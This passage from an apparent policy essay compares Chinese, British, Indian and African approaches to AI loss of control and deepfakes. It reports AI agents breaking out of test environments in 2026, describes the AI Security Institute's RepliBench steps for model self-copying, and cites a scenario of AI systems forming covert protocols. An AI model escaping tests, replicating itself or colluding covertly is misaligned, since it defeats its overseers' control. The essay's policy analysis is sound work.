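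Four months later, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), printed much stronger language. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. The term refers to a runaway process in which AI improves AI, although some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean a burst of progress. Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

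The same paragraph begins with the information environment. Qing Yuan calls manipulation through deepfakes and biased algorithms an existing threat, and reports that in several places in 2026 people faked recordings of politicians and altered historical footage across borders, quickly stirring up public opinion in several countries. The paragraph then turns to attacks on water and electricity systems, autonomous weapons, and finally loss of control, which it introduces as "even more alarming". The essay explicitly ranks loss of control, which is speculative, above information manipulation, which has cases on record. Official texts seldom rank the two.

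However, the warning is only one sentence in a long essay, and the proposed remedies don't match it. Qing Yuan wants technical monitoring, early warnings, emergency plans and red lines, but also wants room for industry to experiment and doesn't call for a slowdown. Qing Yuan recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, because rival powers don't trust each other enough for more. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it is an odd first step for someone who thinks AI could threaten human survival, and it suggests that this worry is not yet shaping policy.

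The essay may also reflect only the journal's view. *Qiushi* does not publish views that the leadership rejects, but much of what it prints never becomes policy. In January the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, had already published a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*).

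### Plans for a law

On November 3, 2026, two weeks before the essay, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, had told a United Nations meeting that research into a broader law was accelerating.

Such announcements may take time to produce results. Scholars had circulated an unofficial draft of a general AI law in August 2023, but in September 2024 Sheehan thought the government had slowed down because it wanted its AI industry to thrive. He expected no text for at least two years, which has turned out about right. Officials also had a practical reason to wait, because they had just seen with ChatGPT how quickly a detailed rule can become obsolete.

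The phrase "whole life" is important for loss of control because the generative AI rules of 2023 exempt whatever a company does before it offers a service to the public. That exemption is sensible for a rule about what people read, since nobody outside the company has read anything yet. But the American agents that broke out in 2026 did so during tests. A Chinese laboratory whose agent did the same would not have violated the generative AI rules, although laws against hacking might apply. A law that covered development would close this gap, but provisions on human control that applied only to released products would not.

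### Concern, diplomacy or control over everything

The main reason to read all this as diplomacy is where the statements appear. Xi spoke at an international conference where China was promoting its own approach to governing AI. The first framework was meant to carry out a Chinese initiative on global AI governance, and both versions came with an official English translation. In 2026 China also set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Talk of humanity's common safety helps present China as the responsible power, especially to developing countries that feel left out of American and European groups.

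Sheehan and Singer considered the diplomatic explanation for the framework and think its main audience is domestic. The CAC released version 2.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week, where China presented a vaguer plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. The first framework also led to Chinese standards, which take far more committee work than a public relations exercise would need. The call for volunteers to help grade risks is also harder to explain as diplomacy than Xi's speech is.

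A more sceptical reading is that the party wants to control AI because an uncontrolled system would be an independent source of power, which it does not tolerate in churches, companies or trade unions either. Sheehan and Singer partly accept this when they describe the fear that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. The party could have this motive and still be sincerely concerned about AI's dangers. Officials would want a way to shut an AI system down whether they feared for human survival or the party's. They would disagree about a system that obeys the party perfectly but harms people, and political loyalty tests for chatbots offer no protection against that.

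Binding law is the best evidence against overstating the change. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. A developer that ignores core socialist values can't launch its chatbot, but no comparable rule requires developers to show that their models won't copy themselves or resist correction. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions monitoring AI's risks, but in general terms and alongside support for research.

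Sheehan's account still holds, because it describes what leaders and their advisers worry about, and this objection is about what the state enforces. The CAC already had years of experience in ordering platforms to remove content, and it can check an answer about Tiananmen in seconds, whereas nobody in any country has a reliable test for whether a model would resist shutdown. The absence of binding rules on loss of control is therefore partly due to a lack of tools, but it also reflects China's priorities. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both its statements and its actions. The Qiushi essay makes their judgement about its statements somewhat less secure, and binding duties for work inside the laboratory, if the new law contains any, would challenge their judgement about its actions.

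Chinese companies seem less worried than the scientists. According to jacquesthibs, the leaders of Chinese laboratories talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". It seems to jacquesthibs that these companies now believe in AI as capable as people but not in AI far beyond them. If so, they expect the self-improvement that frightens Dario Amodei to end at a manageable level, and they have less reason to press their government for limits.

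### Suspicion of American calls to slow down

Chinese state media reported the American warnings of September 2026 quite plainly. On September 10, *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper owned by the *People's Daily*, reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and noted that they were not describing an imminent threat (*2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, a translation by David Cowhig). But when Amodei proposed slowing down, the newspaper attacked the proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in *The Straits Times*.

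The suspicion has some basis in Amodei's plan, which leaves authoritarian states until last and treats the American lead over China as worth protecting. A slowdown by American companies alone would help China catch up. A slowdown would hold China back only if China joined while still behind, or if Washington kept limiting China's access to chips in the meantime. Washington has kept those limits, and on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened them again, including on Chinese use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. In an essay that appeared online the same day, Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of cutting up the global AI industry with export controls and says this erodes the trust needed for joint risk assessments.

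Trump distrusted the same proposals for the opposite reason. On September 26, he said of people who wanted to slow AI down, "What they wanna do is stop our progress", and added that America was far ahead of China (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). He and *Global Times* can't both be right about whom a slowdown would hurt. A verified agreement that bound both countries equally would address both objections, but it would require inspections that neither government has offered.

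Chinese officials also tend to see American products as the source of danger. On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. This is a fear of foreign hackers more than of uncontrolled AI, and the remedy is stronger Chinese defences, which may include stronger Chinese AI. Openly downloadable Chinese models matter here because defenders can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face used one, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more restricted American models had proved less useful. But version 2.0 of China's own framework acknowledges that anyone else can adapt such models too, with little oversight.

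### What Trump and Xi said about guardrails

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After talks in Washington in September, they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In China's account of the talks, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump then told journalists on September 26 that he "would rather not integrate" American and Chinese work, because a country in the lead has no reason to open up.

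They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. That day Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described one of them on television, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a commitment on all major military actions would go much further.

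China's official account is more modest. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It attributes no statement on AI to Trump and mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, so Xinhua was willing to announce some joint commitments. Without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments reached an understanding that China preferred not to publicise or Trump and Bessent described a general exchange as a deal.

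Even as the Americans describe them, the guardrails would not address most of the loss-of-control problem. A rule that a person must approve an attack governs how soldiers use AI. It would not have stopped an agent from breaking out of a commercial laboratory's test environment, because nobody had ordered the breakout. Bessent also insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the contest over AI, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

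Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks mention deepfakes or false news. The two governments would struggle to agree on these, because China makes companies remove content it calls false or harmful, while the United States has told its standards agency to stop listing misinformation as a risk.

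## Britain: a government that put loss of control on the diplomatic agenda

Britain's example suggests that a government can worry about losing control of AI even without leading AI companies at home. Firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Yet Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and three years later a prime minister from a different party urged other nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The example is imperfect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although it has belonged to Google since 2014.

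### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators and pass no new law. Eight weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, where they discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to existential threats. All three signed the statement on the risk of extinction the following week.

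In June Sunak announced the summit and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a £100 million taskforce on the most capable models. Hogarth had called for a slowdown in "the race to God-like AI" in a Financial Times essay that April. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board, and Matt Clifford, another investor, helped prepare the summit as one of Sunak's two representatives. The three companies promised the government early access to their models.

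It is usually hard to trace how ideas about AI risk get into policy. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of Timnit Gebru's institute. They argue that each treats AI's future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes, and they find the same pattern in government policy. The EU's AI Act is based on the assumption that officials can sort systems by risk in advance, Brazil treats AI as a precondition for economic progress, and Britain accepts that models will keep getting more powerful. They discuss each government only briefly and do not settle whether the ideas arrive through lobbying, the media or some other channel. In Britain, one channel was appointment, since Sunak gave the work to people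 who already thought loss of control was a serious danger.

People also moved from government to the companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that it was "a clear conflict of interest" for Clifford to take a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of a public body that funds AI research. Evidently few people had access, though this doesn't show that Clifford's advice in 2023 was self-serving.

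Britain wanted a summit for reasons separate from the advisers' convictions. It had left the EU in 2020, so it had no vote on the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating. Sunak told a London conference that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The most capable models suited this ambition because no established international forum dealt with them. But a summit on election deepfakes could also have given Britain a diplomatic role, so the advisers' convictions probably explain the choice of subject.

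### What the Bletchley Declaration said

A week before the summit, Sunak said at the Royal Society that countries had to address AI's risks to enjoy its benefits (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He described losing control of a superintelligence as an extreme and unlikely case that nobody needed to worry about yet. According to the Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023), he also thought governments should treat AI's dangers as seriously as pandemics and nuclear weapons, but he would not "rush to regulate".

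The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers both deceptive content and loss of control, but gives them different weight. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to it, including the United States, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Deceptive content gets one sentence, in a paragraph that mostly welcomes work already under way in international forums. The next paragraph, on frontier AI, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Disinformation appears there only as something that powerful models may amplify. The signatories' plans for joint research and policy concern frontier AI.

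The declaration created no legal duties, but the preamble to the EU's AI Act repeats its phrase about "unintended issues of control" and credits "international approaches" with identifying the risk. Britain therefore seems to have influenced how European law describes loss of control, despite having no vote in the EU. It had less success in bringing China into the practical work. China was not among the ten countries that joined the EU and AI companies in backing the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement on the summit's second day.

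More than 100 unions, campaign groups and experts had signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that it focused on remote existential risks and shut out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. If people can't tell fact from fiction because there is so much AI-made disinformation, she asked, "is that not existential for democracy?"

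The critics were right about the agenda, but the government's definition of "safety" was not what narrowed it. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the government took the term to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition would cover a fake recording of a politician, but a summit about frontier AI had little reason to discuss a recording that anybody could make with a cheap program.

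### From "safety" to "security"

At the summit, Sunak turned Hogarth's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer. Its founding document listed loss of control, help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the strength of a model's safeguards. It also listed effects on society, including persuasion, biased output and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.

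Fifteen months later the government narrowed this list. In February 2025 Britain refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, partly because it thought the text neglected national security. Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that the new name better reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

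According to Fortune (2025), the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Hogarth insisted that it had concentrated on security from the start. Kyle also said its work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. These assurances are hard to reconcile with the founding document, which named bias as a subject. (Oldenburg and Papyshev list it among the renamed institute's topics, but the official remit excluded it by then.) Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those who objected. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, on the grounds that the most advanced models are themselves vulnerable to cyberattack.

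Freedom of speech had never been one of the institute's main subjects, so the promise to avoid it was probably meant for critics who see misinformation research as a step towards censorship. At the same Munich conference where Kyle announced the new name, Vice President JD Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing speech. Research on loss of control did not raise the same objection, and it stayed in the institute's remit.

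### Three kinds of research

The institute studies loss of control by breaking it into the abilities a model would need. RepliBench, its 2025 set of tests, divides self-copying into steps such as getting money, renting computers, obtaining a copy of the model's own weights (the numbers that make it work) and staying in operation. The best models could already do many of the steps, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Such tests measure whether a model could escape, but give little information about whether it would try. The escapes of 2026, including Kimi K3's at the institute itself, are better evidence of that.

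The AI Security Institute measured how far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models, which companies run on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If a company restricts a dangerous new model, defenders can therefore expect only about half a year before criminals can download something similar.

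The AI Security Institute's research on society includes the work of its Human Influence team, which studies what AI can get people to do. In two years the team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, some of whom took part in the experiments that compared AI with champion debaters. The institute's examples of the danger include state-linked groups that use AI to invent identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies, extremists who use it to recruit, and influence operations in many languages. Only the last is mainly about the information environment. The institute probably kept studying persuasion after its remit changed because persuasion matters for espionage and fraud as well as elections, and because an AI system that had escaped control might use it too.

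### The Online Safety Act and legal lies

Britain deals with false content through a separate law and regulator. The Online Safety Act became law on October 26, 2023, the day of Sunak's speech at the Royal Society. It requires platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

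An earlier version of the Online Safety Bill would have made the largest platforms explain how they treated some legal material that harms adults, including demonstrably false health advice. Ministers dropped this requirement in November 2022 after objections that it threatened free speech. The remaining duties to protect adults mostly cover illegal content, which excludes most political lies.

| False content | Treatment under the 2023 Act |
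|---|---|
| A lie that the sender knows is false and intends to cause real psychological or physical harm | A crime for the sender |
| A foreign state's covert campaign to interfere in an election | Platforms must reduce the risk and remove illegal posts |
| A sexual deepfake of a real person, shared without consent | A crime for the sender, and platforms must act |
| A British activist's fake recording of a candidate | Usually legal |
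| A false rumour that people share in good faith | Legal |
| A chatbot's wrong answer about how to vote | Legal, and many chatbots fall outside the Act |

A week after the summit, a faked recording circulated in which London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, seemed to belittle the annual commemoration of Britain's war dead. Khan later said it had nearly caused serious disorder, but the police found no crime. A new offence of sending false communications did not take effect until January 31, 2024, nearly three months later. Even if it had been in force, it might not have covered the clip, because prosecutors must prove that the sender knew the message was false and meant to cause harm.

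The Act's largest gap, which became obvious in the summer of 2024, is that it does not punish people for spreading false claims they believe. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, a rumour spread that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker, and riots followed in many towns. A court jailed a man in Derby for three months for livestreaming himself pretending to flee a mob, but many of those who passed on the original rumour probably believed it and so committed no offence. Onwurah's committee concluded a year later that the Act would have made little difference even if it had been fully in force. AI was not the main cause of the riots. The Alan Turing Institute counted only 16 viral cases of AI-made fakes or disinformation during that year's general election, so ministers never faced a scandal on the scale of Romania's.

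The EU's Digital Services Act is broader than Britain's Online Safety Act, since it requires large platforms to consider risks to elections even when each post is legal. The British Act requires Ofcom to set up a committee on disinformation, but the committee only gives advice.

### Burnham's proposals and the missing AI bill

Labour won the 2024 election with a promise of binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It had not introduced a bill for them when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that in September Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement during its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. But Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported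 the same day that Britain had not signed an existing declaration, led by Finland, calling for AI to remain under human control.

Burnham was much more forceful on November 30, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He read from a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute remained "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to a transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

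The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants countries to adopt in a "Manchester Compact":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

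The list omits false news and elections, although its fourth point is vague enough to cover almost anything. The third point resembles Dario Amodei's plan, especially since Burnham told the committee that the experts might work inside the laboratories. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and said that even the companies were becoming worried. Executives had helped to persuade him, as they had helped to persuade the British prime minister in 2023.

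Events at home also influenced Burnham. Hackers had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and he said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account. Most of Burnham's firm commitments addressed AI-assisted attacks. A cyber security bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the budget set aside £500 million for strengthening cyber defences, protecting public services and testing frontier AI. For loss of control, he offered principles, a new cabinet committee and a summit in November 2027.

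Two parliamentary committees had already called for new laws that would place duties on AI developers, though they were worried about different harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, recommends an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its examples are present harms, such as sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. It concentrates on equality, privacy and people's right to a remedy, so false political content isn't central there either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began with AI agents that had broken out of their test environments. It found that Britain has no legal power to inspect models or halt their deployment, and that developers have no duty to report incidents.

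In its November 20 reply to the human rights committee, the government stressed the role of existing regulators, much as Sunak's government had in March 2023. Ten days later, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a national AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a case for starting with international principles, because Britain can't send inspectors into laboratories in California or Beijing. But it could require access to any model on sale in Britain, as the EU already does, and it could regulate Google DeepMind's work in London directly. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to act before the 2027 summit, but he gave no date for a bill. Until Parliament passes one, the AI Security Institute can test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees.

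## India and African governments: how development goals shape which AI risks count

Britain can ask Google DeepMind and its American rivals for early access to new models, and they often agree. Most governments have no such company to ask, and their citizens use AI built by foreigners. Many of these governments worry that their countries will miss out on AI, a danger that hardly features in American or British warnings. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of African AI policy, opens with his remark.

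India shares this worry but is in a stronger position. Its roughly 900 million internet users make it a market that foreign platforms can't easily abandon, and it has startups that train their own models with public money. It has used that strength to set very short deadlines for removing deepfakes, but it has only made recommendations on loss of control.

### Loss of control in India's guidelines

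In July 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed a committee, led by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, to work out how the country should govern AI. MeitY published the committee's report, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), that November. The guidelines have no legal force. One of their seven principles, or *sutras*, is "Innovation over Restraint", which gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal. The committee sees no need for a separate AI law yet, because it thinks existing laws on technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime cover many of the risks. The headline of a newspaper report, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), is a fair description of how the guidelines treat AI developers.

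The committee sorts AI risks into six categories: malicious use (such as deepfakes), bias and discrimination, poor transparency, systemic risks (such as market concentration), threats to national security, and loss of control. The ten-point overview near the front, the part busy officials are most likely to read, lists all of these except loss of control.

The committee's remedies are fairly modest. It warns that AI systems can develop in ways that are hard to predict, and it wants people to be able to review or override them at critical decision points. Where systems act too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, it suggests circuit breakers and automated checks. These are sensible precautions against a faulty trading program or power grid controller, but they don't address a model that works around its own off switch.

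In one paragraph, the committee goes further and writes that advanced systems may create "covert protocols" among themselves, run disinformation campaigns and cause "disruptive loss of control". This scenario combines the concerns about disinformation and loss of control, because AI systems would be spreading propaganda without orders.

The committee's method favours risks that have already done damage. The committee wants India to classify risks by "empirical evidence of harm", and it proposes a national database to which companies could report AI incidents without fear of penalties. Over time, the database should provide plenty of evidence about deepfakes or biased lending but much less about loss of control, because the committee uses a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that covers only events leading to a specific harm. An AI agent that escaped its test environment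 without causing harm would not be counted. The committee partly makes up for this by recommending research on future risks and simulation exercises, though these tend to influence budget decisions less than records of people already harmed.

The government's summaries of the guidelines list different risks. In December 2025, its press office gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of AI's risks (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Two months later, the bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) included loss of control and repeated the committee's call for compulsory human oversight in sensitive sectors, though this is still only a recommendation.

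### The incidents behind the deepfake rules

The committee called deepfakes "a growing menace to society" and asked for immediate action. Three months later, the government issued binding rules on synthetic media. Officials did not tie the rules to any single event, and pressure had been building for more than two years.

In November 2023 a video spread that put the face of the film star Rashmika Mandanna on another woman's body. Within days, the ministry reminded platforms of their duties. Prime Minister Narendra Modi also warned publicly about deepfakes, mentioning a video that seemed to show him performing a Gujarati folk dance. Fact-checkers found that it was a genuine recording of a lookalike.

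During India's 2024 general election, faked clips showed two Bollywood actors criticising Modi. Many other political uses of AI were less sinister. Some politicians cloned their own voices for phone calls that greeted voters by name. LawSikho, a legal training company, cites industry reports of more than 50 million calls with cloned voices before the vote, though that figure may be unreliable. On May 6, the Election Commission told parties to take down fake material within three hours of learning about it, the same limit the government later set for platforms.

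That November, on the eve of a state election in Maharashtra, Modi's party posted recordings in which opposition politicians seemed to discuss funding their campaign with bitcoin. The politicians denied it, and fact-checkers found signs that AI had produced most of the clips. As in Slovakia, a political party helped spread the recordings.

Concern about sexual images probably shaped the new rules at least as much as concern about elections. The committee noted that deepfakes harm women most. On January 2, 2026, during the scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about them. The rules came out less than six weeks later.

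### Three hours to remove a post

The rules amend India's existing regulations for online platforms. The ministry published them on February 10, 2026, and they took effect on February 20, which gave companies ten days to comply, as Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) points out. The ministry's answers to common questions, MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* (2026), list the new deadlines:

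| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court or government order to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or a doctored image of a person | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other requests for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| A general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, confirmed the two shortest limits to parliament in August, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

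India's labelling rules cover audio, images and video that look real. They exempt written text and good-faith editing, and the digital-rights group SFLC.in welcomed both exemptions in *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026). ThePrint (2026) reports that platforms must have users declare AI-made material, verify the declarations, label the material prominently and embed data that make it traceable. Platforms must also use automated tools against unlawful fakes, and may not let anyone remove a label. These requirements are close to those in China's labelling rules of five months earlier. In some cases, Indian platforms must also reveal a user's identity to the person who complained, and SFLC.in objects that the rules set out no procedure for this.

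A platform that misses the deadline loses "safe harbour", the immunity that Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives companies for what their users post. Normally, only the person who uploads a defamatory deepfake is liable for it, but a platform without safe harbour can be liable too. Unlike a fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, this penalty has no fixed maximum, because it depends on who sues and what prosecutors charge.

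Users who make unlawful fakes are subject to ordinary criminal law. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published six days after the rules took effect, corrects two passages in the English text that cited the code of criminal procedure but omitted the penal code.

A platform has a strong incentive to delete flagged content even when it is probably legal. Suppose its lawyers see only a 5% chance that a court would find a satirical clip unlawful. The clip earns a few rupees in advertising, while a lost case could cost millions, so deleting it is cheaper. SFLC.in expects the short deadlines to eliminate human review and lead to over-censorship. Officials reply that the companies have the technical means to comply, which is true of Google and Meta but more doubtful for a small Indian forum.

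### Who decides what is unlawful

The government presented the rules as a response to deepfakes, but their most powerful provision, the three-hour limit, speeds up the removal of all unlawful content, including genuine videos made without AI.

The three-hour limit also reached the public late. A draft from October 2025 had kept the 36-hour limit (ThePrint, *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs*, 2026), so people who commented on the draft had no reason to discuss three hours. The Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital-rights group, complained that the final text added sweeping prohibitions that were not in the draft (NewsClick, *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users*, 2026). The consultation did lead the ministry to drop a requirement that labels cover 10% of an image (Singh, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, 2026).

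Many of the orders come through Sahyog, a Home Ministry online portal that lets various agencies and state governments send removal notices. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) criticises its lack of transparency and quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation's prediction that it would become "the primary censorship tool", because it is fast and involves no hearing or independent review. X challenged the portal in court and lost in September 2025. The following month the government ruled that only senior officials could issue notices and that they must give reasons, which offers some protection against overzealous local police but not against the government itself.

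The Indian government has suppressed accurate or at least arguable material before. In January 2023 it used emergency powers to make YouTube and Twitter take down clips of a BBC documentary about Modi's conduct during the 2002 Gujarat riots. In February 2024 a minister accused Google of breaking the law after its Gemini chatbot answered that some experts had described Modi's policies as fascist. Within days the ministry advised companies to get government permission before releasing under-tested AI models to Indian users. Gemini's answer seems to have prompted this demand, which was close to China's system of approving chatbots before launch. The ministry withdrew it two weeks later, after startups protested.

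Indian courts can still stop the government, though, which is the main difference from China. In September 2024, in a case brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra, the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that would have let a government unit decide which statements about the government's business were false. The label requirements have the plausible purpose of protecting people from deception. The two-hour limit for sexual images also has a plausible purpose, since every hour matters to the victim. The three-hour limit for complying with government orders is harder to defend because it leaves almost no time to challenge them in court.

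At the end of March 2026 the ministry proposed further amendments, which it called "clarificatory and procedural". The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and rights groups, said in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) that the amendments risked expanding censorship and weakening due process. One proposal would keep the AI label on screen throughout a video. SFLC.in (2026) doubts that permanent labels are technically feasible, since people can remove watermarks digitally.

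### The summit in New Delhi

India's new rules came into force one day after governments gathered in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park. The summits' names reflect a change of emphasis, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a newsletter article from the AI researcher Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, approved of what it called a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

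India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with the names of 90 countries, the EU and a UN development fund. The text covers affordable access to AI, economic growth, scientific research, skills and energy use, but does not mention loss of control or disinformation. Its section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and praises voluntary measures by industry, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration as a whole.

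The declaration can't have omitted disinformation because India lacked interest, given what India was doing at home that same week. To win endorsement from the United States, China and Russia, it had to avoid subjects on which they disagree, including false content. The United States and Britain had both refused to sign the previous summit's text. Disagreement is a weaker explanation for the omission of loss of control, because China, the United States and India had all accepted language about it at Bletchley. It looks as though the host largely decides which risks a summit discusses and most guests then sign, so a signature is weak evidence of what a government worries about.

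Companies signed a separate text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls these "a pair of safety commitments", though neither deals with shutting a system down. Testing in Hindi or Swahili can still matter a great deal for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may grant it in a language its developers hardly checked. On the sidelines of the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips. A foreword to the guidelines had included the complaint that a few global players hold most of the world's computing power, data and models, and the summit was largely an effort to get India a bigger share.

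### How African governments describe AI

Twelve African countries, including Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda and Ethiopia, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana did not. The study by Iluobe and Selvan is a better guide to what African governments think than the list of endorsements, because Iluobe and Selvan read what the governments had published.

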